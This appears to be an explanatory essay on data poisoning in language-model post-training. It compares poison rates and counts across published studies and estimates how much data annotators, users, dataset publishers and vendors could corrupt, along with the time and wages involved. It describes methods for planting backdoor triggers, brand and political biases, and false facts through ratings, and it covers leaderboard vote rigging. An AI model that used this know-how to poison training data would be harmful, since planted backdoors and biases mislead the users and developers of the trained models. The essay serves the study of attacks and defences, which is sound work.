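# Poison rates in post-training experiments and the data access real attackers could have

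## What is a poison rate, and why does attacker access matter?

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as they want. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by a stated total. In experiments on language models, researchers usually choose this rate, since they control the whole dataset. A real attacker is limited to the data they can access, which may be a small part of the whole.

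A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Post-training datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets and come from different people, so attackers have different opportunities to tamper with the data.

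### The stages of post-training and who supplies the data

Many later post-training recipes grew out of InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents InstructGPT more fully than leading laboratories now document their models. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts paired with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the responses. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, which came partly from the contractors and partly from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, with a cap of 200 per user ID.

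Fine-tuning sets have grown since then, and models now write much of their content. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe of 2024, which uses about a million examples in its SFT stage. Most are synthetic, generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. An SFT example may therefore come from a contractor, a customer or another company's model.

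After SFT, the developer usually trains the model on comparisons between responses. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is a large part of the method's appeal. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. According to Lambert, preference data now comes from paid annotators, often working through a data vendor, from ordinary users who choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up, and from AI models used in place of human judges. Some developers train later models on the user feedback, while others use it only to compare existing models.

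The pairs can be used to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a score r(x, y) to response y on prompt x. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the assistant towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. This stage uses no new human labels. The 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's PPO stage all came from customers. An annotator's labels therefore affect the assistant indirectly, through a reward model that was also trained on every other annotator's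 labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the DPO loss in the same form as the reward model's, with β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) in place of the score r. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the SFT model. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to the SFT model. The same suppliers provide the pairs, but a corrupted pair now affects the assistant directly.

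For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the developer does not need preference data. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and a common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a fixed rule scores them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) lists the usual simple checks, which are whether the completion has the required format and whether the right answer is in the answer field. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the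 right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that GRPO uses no external preference labels, so an attacker cannot compromise it by poisoning preference data. But someone still has to supply the questions and reference answers, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoned training prompts can plant hidden behaviour at this stage too.

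Few current models go through these stages only once. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merges them into one. A poison rate for all of such a model's post-training data would be hard to interpret. Even Tülu 3, a fairly simple recipe, has about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

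### What the attacker wants

The best-known kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word or phrase. In their fine-tuning experiments, Sanderson and colleagues use an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer as the trigger. They append it to harmful requests in the training data and replace the refusals with compliant answers. The poisoned model then complies with harmful requests that contain the sentence and still refuses those that don't. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Researchers also test the model without the trigger to distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of safety training, which would make the model comply with or without the trigger.

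An attacker may instead want a targeted bias, which needs no secret phrase. The model gives slanted or false answers to any user who raises a chosen subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used only prompts and votes on the model's answers, which an ordinary user can submit, to insert invented facts, make a model more likely to write insecure code and plant false financial news.

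An attacker with the cruder aim of general degradation wants the model to get worse at everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this availability poisoning and classes it separately from targeted and backdoor attacks. The simplest method is to supply wrong labels, though NIST warns that this may take a large percentage of the data. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice, because the model's ordinary test scores fall.

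These aims plausibly need different budgets because they face different amounts of competing data, meaning clean examples that teach the opposite of the poison on similar inputs, such as refusals of harmful requests. Training data usually contains some. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in the clean examples, so little in the data contradicts what the attacker attaches to it. A bias about a well-known company competes with every clean example that mentions the company, and degradation competes with nearly all clean examples. How far this holds needs to be tested, but a rate that is enough for a backdoor should not be taken as enough to degrade the whole model, or vice versa.

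### Share, count and cost

The poison rate is p = K/N, where K is the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) and N is the total number of examples, but N can refer to different totals. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tune on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 are refusals, and they give their SFT poison rate as a share of the refusals alone. They report that a rate of 2 percent produces an attack success rate above 90 percent, measured before any later training stage. Two percent of the refusals is 90 examples, or 0.37 percent of the full fine-tuning set. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who assumes the wrong total could misjudge the number of poisoned examples by a factor of more than five.

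Even once the total is settled, the same attack can look large by share and small by count, or the reverse. For example, one fine-tuning set might have 52,000 examples and another a million, about the size of Tülu 3's.

| Attacker's budget | Set of 52,000 | Set of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the set | 520 examples | 10,000 examples |
| 250 examples | 0.48 percent | 0.025 percent |

If an attack needs 1 percent of the data, moving from the smaller set to the larger one multiplies the attacker's work by nineteen, turning a job that one determined person could finish in a few weeks into a job for an organisation. If the attack instead needs 250 examples regardless of the set's size, the larger set gives no protection, and the poison rate drops to a level that looks negligible. An experimenter who tests only the smaller set at 1 percent will see the attack succeed in both cases and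 cannot tell which one holds.

Percentages have nevertheless been the customary unit. The form used for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. Anthropic has called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a percentage of pretraining data, because training sets grow with the models and a fixed percentage soon amounts to more text than anyone would plant. It made this point when presenting *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study. In the study's experiments, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data.

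Cost is the third unit, and it covers money, time and the risk of getting caught. Writing the examples is rarely the expensive part. In the same account, Anthropic says that creating 250 malicious documents is trivial compared with creating millions, and that the main limit on attackers has been getting their material into the training data at all. How hard that is depends on the attacker. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. An outsider who wanted a vendor's access would have to build a business that could win such a contract, whereas an existing vendor that turned malicious would be paid by the victim for the poisoned data.

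### Who could place the poison

Attacker access is the part of a pipeline's data that a person or organisation can write, label or alter. An attacker's budget is how much poisoned data that access lets them place, measured as a share of the dataset, a number of examples and a cost. Four kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in discussions of post-training.

- An annotator writes responses or labels pairs for pay, and can corrupt the tasks that the employer assigns.
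- A user writes prompts and votes on answers in the finished product, and has influence only if the developer trains on them.
- A dataset publisher puts examples on a public site and controls every one of them, but does not decide who downloads the set or what they mix it with.
- A data vendor recruits annotators and delivers their work in batches, and could alter anything in a delivery before the developer sees it.

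These positions differ in what an attacker can change, as well as in how much data they can reach. A label flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses without changing their text, requires only the ability to label. A backdoor in preference data usually also requires the ability to put a trigger in the prompt. Sanderson and colleagues give their attacker both abilities and pick the poisoned pairs at random from the whole dataset. An annotator who sees only assigned tasks, with prompts someone else wrote, could not do the same. The contractors who wrote some of InstructGPT's prompts had somewhat more freedom.

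There is less evidence about these positions than about the attacks. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that an adversary could perhaps become one, but they acknowledge that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less than the poisoning of web pages.

Experimenters can still have good reason to give the attacker generous access. NIST defends tests in which the attacker knows everything about the system by arguing that they show how it performs in the worst case, and the same argument supports generous access to the data. If an experiment grants more access than any annotator, user, publisher or vendor has, a successful attack shows that the training method can absorb the behaviour from that much poison, but not whether anyone could deliver it. A failed attack is more informative in one respect, since an attack that fails with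 5 percent of the labels will probably fail with a tenth of that. Smaller amounts of poison can be harder to defend against, however. NIST observes that filters which clean the training data work better when poison makes up a relatively large fraction of it, so a filter that succeeds in a generous experiment may miss a smaller attack.

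## What poison rates do published experiments use, and of what total?

Published experiments on post-training have used poison rates from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, and poison counts from 10 examples to more than 10,000. A higher rate can mean fewer poisoned examples if the dataset is smaller. In one study, 10 poisoned examples made up about 1 percent of the dataset, while in another, 52 made up 0.1 percent of a much larger one.

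### Three early experiments

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", control a model's answers even on tasks whose training data the attacker had not poisoned. They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In their main experiment, the training data came from ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. They inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the ten. Each poisoned example mentioned James Bond and carried the favourable label ("positive" or "not toxic"). In the stronger version of the attack, this label was false. In the stealthier "clean-label" version, it was correct, so a human checker would have found nothing wrong.

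To pick effective examples, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a simple linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word or phrase to give the text a score s. Training on a text labelled positive raises the trigger's weight in proportion to n / (1 + e^s), where n is the number of times the trigger occurs. This expression is about 2.6 for a text with three mentions and a score of −2. It is about 0.12 for a text with one mention and a score of +2, so it would take 22 such texts to match the first. They therefore looked for texts that repeat the trigger and that a language model rates as negative. On the real models, with 100 falsely labelled examples, this method had a higher success rate than random selection on unseen toxicity tasks (70.7 percent against 37.7) but a lower one on unseen sentiment tasks (69.2 against 83.8).

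The test inputs were negative texts with the name James Bond inserted, drawn from thirteen tasks that were absent from the training data. After training on 100 falsely labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8 percent of these texts as positive. With correctly labelled examples, the figure was 55.6 percent for 100 examples and 77.6 percent for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. These results came after ten passes (epochs) through the training data. After two epochs, the attack with false labels worked on 21.4 percent of the texts. Filtering out the 6.3 percent of training examples that were hardest for the model to predict removed half the poisoned examples, and retraining on the rest cut the attack's success rate to 35.2 percent.

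A second experiment aimed to make the model fail on any task whenever the trigger appeared. Its training data covered 756 tasks, and the poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer. Scores on unseen tasks fell by 39.3 points on average when the trigger was present. But when the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost, so an attacker with access to only a couple of tasks would have achieved little even with plenty of examples.

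Wan and colleagues reported the number of poisoned examples but not the poison rate. In their main experiment, 100 poisoned examples are about 2 percent of the roughly 5,000 total. Sanderson and colleagues cite the paper as showing near-perfect success with less than 1 percent of the data poisoned, which does not match the 100-example attack.

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, reported percentages instead. They wanted to change models in ways a user might not notice, such as making them keep mentioning a brand or refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. Their method, AutoPoison, adds a hidden order to an ordinary instruction, for example to include "McDonald's" in the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo answers the altered instruction, and the attacker pairs that answer with the original instruction. The resulting example looks like a normal exchange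 that happens to mention McDonald's.

Shu and colleagues used a training set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They drew a random pool of 5,200 examples, made poisoned versions of them, and replaced enough of the originals with these versions to poison 1 to 10 percent of the training set. The percentages refer to all 52,000 examples, not to the pool, so the number of poisoned examples ranged from 520 to 5,200.

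They fine-tuned OPT models of three sizes, up to 6.7 billion parameters, and tested them on about 15,000 instructions written by people. The share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose with the poison rate, and the larger models were more susceptible. Inserting "at McDonald's" at random places in existing answers had less effect. An invented brand worked better than a real one, and the models also learned to repeat a web link exactly. The refusal attack also spread to new questions, but the middle-sized model learned it fastest. Text quality and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed close to those of a clean model. The MMLU result is weak evidence of stealth because the clean model scored about 25 percent, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions, so there was little ability for the poison to damage.

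Yan, Yadav and colleagues used a much lower rate the same year in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). They trained models to behave as if every question on a chosen topic came with a hidden instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. They call this a backdoor, but acknowledge that it is strictly a targeted poisoning attack. They poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of those examples (0.1 percent) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0 to 40 percent.

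Most of the paper's experiments used 520 poisoned examples, or 1 percent. At that rate, 44.5 percent of the answers about Biden were negative, only 4.5 points more than with a tenth as much poison. Yan and colleagues also tried AutoPoison at 1 percent, and 10.5 percent of the answers were negative. AutoPoison attached the hidden instruction to random training questions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with Biden, whereas Virtual Prompt Injection used only questions about Biden. Experiments with the same poison rate can therefore differ greatly in how many examples teach the behaviour.

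### The studies side by side

Later experiments applied these attacks to other training stages and used them to test defences. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) poisoned preference data so that the word "SUDO" would make the model give harmful answers. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of attacks that insert a name, place, animal or year into one kind of writing task. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) planted biases at very high poison rates. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) poisoned models to test a method of repairing them.

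| Study | Stage | Poison count | Total | Stated rate | What the total contains | Replaces or adds | Reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, main experiment | SFT | 20 to 400 | About 5,000 | None | Ten sentiment and toxicity datasets | Adds | Attacker can place a few examples, such as 50 to 500, in a much larger pool |
| Shu and colleagues | SFT | 520 to 5,200 | 52,000 | 1 to 10% | General instructions | Replaces | Measures how much poison the attack needs |
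| Yan and colleagues | SFT | 52; usually 520 | 52,000 | 0.1%; usually 1% | General instructions | Replaces | A low rate is stealthier |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO | 212 to 4,253 | About 42,530 | 0.5 to 10% | Preference pairs about harmlessness | Alters existing pairs | Looks for the rate at which the attack survives PPO |
| Sanderson and colleagues, fine-tuning | SFT | About 22 to 180 | 4,500 | 0.5 to 4% | Refusals only, out of 24,500 examples | Replaces | Smallest rate that supports a later attack, or a higher one for a clearer effect |
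| Sanderson and colleagues, preferences | DPO, or reward model and PPO | Up to about 4,250 | About 42,530 | Up to 10% | Preference pairs about harmlessness | Alters existing pairs | Compares attacks across stages |
| Sun and colleagues | SFT | 10 | 1,010 | About 1% | 20 ordinary tasks plus the poison | Adds | Imitates an unvetted public dataset |
| Das and colleagues | SFT and DPO | Set by the ratio | Set by the ratio | 5, 33, 50 and 100% | Biased examples plus any clean ones | Builder chooses the mix | Stress test; attacker builds the model |
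| Kim and Lee | SFT | 10,400 | 52,000 | 20% | General instructions | Replaces | 10% was too weak and 30% harmed ordinary performance |

The total for Sanderson and colleagues' preference data is inferred. They used the same public subset as Rando and Tramèr, and the total assumes they used all of it.

The three studies with 52,000 examples are the easiest to compare. Kim and Lee poisoned 200 times as many examples as Yan and colleagues in their smallest attack. The two teams were planting different behaviours, so this doesn't show that Kim and Lee needed that many, but describing both as poisoning a small subset of the data would hide the difference in number.

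### How the total changes the rate

Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning rate is a share of the refusals alone, so 2 percent means only 90 examples. There is some logic to this, because the refusals are the competing data, but the paper then adds this rate to the one for preference data, which is a share of a different total. It compares two ways of reaching a total rate of 1.5 percent: 0.5 percent in fine-tuning plus 1 percent in DPO, or 1.5 percent in DPO alone. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples and 1 percent of the preference pairs is about 425, so the first option uses roughly 450 poisoned examples and the second nearly 640. An attacker who pays for each example would therefore pay much less for the first.

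Counting tokens instead of examples changes the rate. Sun and colleagues' 10 poisoned examples are about 1 percent of the examples, but their roughly 3,000 tokens are 1.8 percent of the 171,000 tokens in the training set. Since SFT trains the model to predict a response token by token, a long poisoned response can influence it more than a short clean one. The token share may be higher than 1.8 percent, because the paper's figure implies 300 tokens per poisoned example, while the responses in that configuration were supposed to be about 500 words long.

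Rando and Tramèr give the rate for 212 poisoned pairs as 0.05 percent in one place and 0.5 percent in others. The 0.05 percent figure is a misprint. Their 10 percent setting has 4,253 poisoned pairs, which implies a total of about 42,530, and 212 is 0.5 percent of that. The 0.5 percent rate covers only the preference data about harmlessness. The paper's first fine-tuning stage also used data about helpfulness, and a rate for both sets together would be lower.

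At low rates, the poison percentage is nearly the same whether poison replaces clean data or adds to it. Adding 10 examples to 1,000 gives 0.99 percent, and replacing 10 of 1,000 gives 1 percent. The gap grows at higher rates. Kim and Lee replaced 10,400 of 52,000 examples, which is 20 percent, but adding the same number would have given 16.7 percent. Replacement also removes clean examples, which may include competing data, and it requires more access. A user who submits conversations can only add to a dataset, while a publisher or vendor can alter existing data.

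A poison rate doesn't measure how many times the model trains on each poisoned example. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, Sun and colleagues for up to six, Yan and colleagues for three with their 7-billion-parameter models, and Sanderson and colleagues for one per stage. Over a whole run, Wan and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples were therefore presented 1,000 times in total, while Sanderson and colleagues' 90 were presented 90 times. Repetition doesn't change the poison rate, because the clean examples repeat too, but in Wan and colleagues' experiment it turned a weak attack into a strong one.

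### Why the rates run high

Small datasets partly explain why experiments don't use lower poison rates. PoisonForge uses 1,000 clean examples, so a single poisoned example is already 0.1 percent, and testing a lower rate would require a larger dataset.

Limited computing power helps to keep the datasets small. Kim and Lee tried every combination of four triggers and two target behaviours on four models, which makes 32 poisoned models before any repair. Each took five to eight hours to fine-tune on four A100 processors, 160 to 256 hours in all. With a million examples of similar length, this would take about nineteen times as long. Money also restricts the choice of data. Rando and Tramèr altered an existing public dataset because they considered it too expensive to hire annotators and collect new preferences. But neither constraint explains why researchers would poison 10,400 examples in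 a dataset rather than 52, since the computing bill would be the same.

That choice has more to do with earlier papers and the need for a visible effect. Kim and Lee began at 30 percent because previous work had done so. Keeping to an established rate makes sense when comparing two attacks or two defences, since changing the rate would confuse the comparison, but it can also preserve a number that was never based on what an attacker could do. Kim and Lee then found that most of their triggers worked poorly at 10 percent, while 30 percent damaged the model's ordinary answers for little gain, so they settled on 20 percent as moderate and realistic. Their evidence supports "moderate" as a description of the trade-off between a strong attack and a usable model, but it does not show that anyone could replace a fifth of a developer's training data.

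Weak attacks are also hard to measure. Kim and Lee tested each model on 218 instructions, so an attack that worked 1 percent of the time would produce about two successes, which could easily be errors by the model that judged the answers. To get a clear result, researchers can use more test prompts or strengthen the attack. Sun and colleagues trained for up to six epochs so that the poison would have its full effect, and Sanderson and colleagues raised their fine-tuning rate from 0.5 to 2 percent in the PPO experiments to separate the results more clearly. A rate chosen this way is enough for the attack to work but may be well above the minimum.

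What researchers consider a low rate has shifted accordingly. Das and colleagues describe earlier work as focused on low rates, by which they mean 5 percent or less. Rando and Tramèr thought 5 percent might be impractical for a real attacker. In their dataset, it would mean more than 2,100 corrupted preference pairs.

### The case for high rates

The simplest reason to use enough poison to plant a backdoor reliably is that if the backdoor never forms, a low attack success rate after the repair is not evidence that the repair worked. However, success with that much poison doesn't show whether the repair would work equally well on a backdoor planted with less.

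Das and colleagues go further and treat high rates as stress tests that expose the limits of a defence. This is reasonable if more poison makes the attack harder to remove, but more poison does not always make the attack stronger. In their experiments, Virtual Prompt Injection produced about as much negative bias with 5 percent of the data poisoned as with 100 percent. A high rate is also not a hard test for every defence. Filters work better on larger amounts of poison, according to NIST, so the same 50 percent could be a severe test of model repair and an easy one for a filter.

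Their other argument assumes a different attacker, who builds a model to spread political or commercial bias, controls all of its training data, and can publish the finished model on a site such as Hugging Face. No annotator quota or vendor contract limits this attacker's choice of poison rate, so 100 percent is realistic. The threat is real, but the victim is whoever downloads the model. The results cannot be carried over to an annotator or user who supplies a small part of someone else's data. Among attackers who supply data to someone else, the closest case is a dataset publisher whose victim trains only on that dataset.

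## How much of the data can one annotator or user control?

In the post-training datasets with published workforce figures, an annotator's average share ranges from about 4 percent to less than 0.01 percent, mostly because some developers relied on a few dozen people and others recruited thousands. A user of a chat product normally has a much smaller share than a paid annotator. But users can open extra accounts, and in one experiment 100 ratings were enough to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

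### The InstructGPT contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. If the contractors had split the work equally, each would have handled about 2.5 percent of it, or roughly 320 of the 12,725 fine-tuning prompts and 830 of the 33,207 reward-model prompts. Assuming an equal split can be badly wrong, as it was for Anthropic's data, discussed below.

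A contractor could also alter more training examples than these numbers indicate. For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the reward model trained on every pair within the ranking. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so 830 rankings give about 5,000 to 30,000 preference pairs. Reversing a ranking would flip all of its pairs. The contractor's share stays near 2.5 percent whether we count rankings or pairs, but the number of poisoned examples depends heavily on which we count. Rankings are probably the fairer unit, because pairs from the same ranking have so much in common. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, this overlap made the reward model overfit after a single pass.

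A single contractor submission could also become several examples in the fine-tuning data. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts. For some of them, they supplied one instruction with several sample questions and answers, and OpenAI made a training example from each question, with the other questions and answers as context. A malicious contractor who wrote one instruction with five bad answers would have created five poisoned examples.

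The cap of 200 prompts per user ID applied to OpenAI's customers, not its contractors, so it does not conflict with these averages. A customer who reached the cap would have supplied 0.6 percent of the reward-model prompts. That is 37 times as many prompts as the average customer in that dataset, who supplied about five. Customers could have planted a trigger phrase, but they provided only the prompts, and contractors ranked the responses.

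### A few people do most of the work

Anthropic's early preference data was divided unevenly among annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers accounted for about 80 percent of the data. They averaged about 4 percent each, so the largest contributor must have supplied at least that much. The project eventually collected about 162,000 comparisons, so if the proportions stayed the same, the 20 made about 6,500 each on average. The paper's table of worker demographics covers 143 people, and an equal split among them would give each only 0.7 percent.

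These workers also had more freedom than an annotator who only labels finished pairs. They wrote their own messages to the model, chose between two responses, and continued the conversation, making about four comparisons per conversation. One person could therefore put a trigger in the prompt and also decide which response won. Anthropic selected workers by checking samples of their writing rather than the quality of their labels, because it expected people who wrote well to judge well. A malicious worker who wrote interesting conversations could have joined the select group that Anthropic kept on throughout the project.

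The average prolific worker's share of 4 percent is close to the 5 percent that Rando and Tramèr doubted a real attacker could reach. They used the harmlessness part of this dataset, where 4 percent would be about 1,700 of the roughly 42,000 comparisons. But the worker would have to corrupt every label to poison that much. A worker who corrupted one label in ten to keep an ordinary-looking record would poison only 0.4 percent of the data.

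In larger projects, the average contributor supplies a much smaller share of the data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated. They submitted about 153,000 messages, or 11 each on average, which is 0.007 percent of the total. Contributions were again uneven, and a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Kilcher and colleagues also suspect that some volunteers used automated methods to enter data. The site awarded points and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which would have given an attacker an innocent-looking reason to submit a great deal.

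The newest release in Nvidia's HelpSteer series has the largest documented paid workforce of the four. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on 40,476 preference pairs. Three to five people judged each pair, which makes roughly 121,000 to 202,000 judgements, or 19 to 32 per annotator on average.

| Dataset | People | Work counted | Average per person | Average share |
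|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reward model | About 40 contractors | 33,207 rankings | 830 | 2.5% |
| Anthropic, prolific workers only | About 20 crowdworkers | 80% of about 162,000 comparisons | 6,500 | 4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 annotators | 121,000 to 202,000 judgements | 19 to 32 | 0.016% |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | About 153,000 messages | 11 | 0.007% |

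Even these numbers overstate the average HelpSteer3 annotator's influence, because other people judged the same pairs. But a single annotator could remove a pair from the dataset, because Wang and colleagues discarded any pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. A malicious annotator could have used this option to delete clean examples that competed with the poison, although the average annotator saw only a few dozen pairs.

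An annotator's share of a specialised subset can be much larger than their share of the whole dataset. HelpSteer3 used separate pools of annotators for science, programming and languages other than English, with requirements such as a relevant degree or work experience as a software engineer. Specialist pools are bound to be smaller than the whole workforce. Polish made up 2.2 percent of the 8,063 multilingual pairs, or about 177. If ten people (an invented number) had split the Polish judgements equally, each would have supplied 10 percent of them, but less than 0.1 percent of all judgements in the dataset. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour only in Polish, or only when it writes a particular programming language, might care more about their share of that subset.

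It is hard to tell which of these workforces most resembles those behind current commercial models. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, directly or through vendors. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and its collection methods. The shift to specialists could raise or lower an annotator's share of the data, because the total number of annotators may be large while only a handful can judge a given subject.

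### Conversations, ratings and votes from users

Users can influence post-training data through their conversations, their ratings in a chat product, and their votes on public comparison sites.

Conversations from one site can end up in a dataset built elsewhere. Wang and colleagues took the general and scientific prompts for HelpSteer3 from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and chatbots. They selected about 23,600, or 2.4 percent. If the selection had been random, a user with 1,000 conversations in WildChat could have expected about 24 of them to end up in HelpSteer3. Only the user's side of those conversations would have been kept, because the team generated new responses with 17 other models.

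Users have more control where developers train on ratings, because training reinforces the answers that users rate highly. But unlike an annotator who writes responses, a user must first get the model to produce the false or harmful answer.

In an attack designed by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two specified answers depending on the result. One answer is true and the other is the attacker's false claim, for example that a "wag" is an African animal. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little left to change. When tested, GPT-5 gave the false answer to such prompts about 43 percent of the time. The researchers then trained much smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, using Kahneman-Tversky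 Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual answers rated good or bad and does not need pairs.

With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the model chose the false claim about invented things on 51 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent. The rate rose to 65 percent when the attacker added the target question, such as "What is a wag?", to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 percent. The smallest attack, which used 100 poisoned ratings, had a statistically significant effect. Even after the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 clean ratings, the model picked the false news 73 percent of the time.

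The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Poisoning up to 2,000 of 5,000 ratings did not make it repeat the false news or describe the invented animals. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 percent of the time. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60 percent of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. With DPO, the reported effects were only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent in open-ended answers, though they describe these results as comparable to those with KTO.

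An attacker therefore needs about 100 ratings to measurably affect a small model, and perhaps thousands to change what the model writes about a new subject. Hillel and colleagues assumed a single user throughout. They did not test a commercial product, where 100 ratings might be mixed with millions of others and the provider may limit or screen what one account submits.

Strangers can have a motive to vote dishonestly on public comparison sites. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simulated attack on the ranking. The attacker first identifies which model wrote each answer, which a simple classifier using the answer's words could do with more than 95 percent accuracy.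 The attacker then votes for their chosen model whenever it appears.

In the simulation, 696 dishonest votes moved the second-ranked model to first place, and 3,127 votes moved the fifth-ranked model to first. The attacker needed 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes, about 65 per vote, because the site picks models at random and usually shows two models other than the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient strategy that also manipulates votes between other models, since these affect the ranking too. With this strategy, a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position, even with about 1.7 million past votes on record.

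These attacks target a ranking, not a trained model. A few hundred votes may be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched competitors, but this does not show that the same number would change a model's behaviour. The evidence about access is still relevant to model training. When the researchers approached Chatbot Arena, it already had rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users, and was adding login and reCAPTCHA tests. Its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

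### Hours and wages

The HelpSteer3 data gives a rough idea of how long an honest comparison takes. The conversation before the two responses averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695, so an annotator reads about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 English words. That takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute. Allowing another minute to choose a response and write the required one or two sentences of justification brings the total to five minutes. The table below uses this estimate and an assumed wage of $20 an hour. It also shows how many annotators with an average workload would have to corrupt all their work.

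| Poisoned examples | Time | Wages | InstructGPT contractors | Prolific Anthropic workers | HelpSteer3 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | $170 | 1 | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | $1,700 | 2 | 1 | 32 to 53 |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | $17,000 | 13 | 2 | About 320 to 530 |

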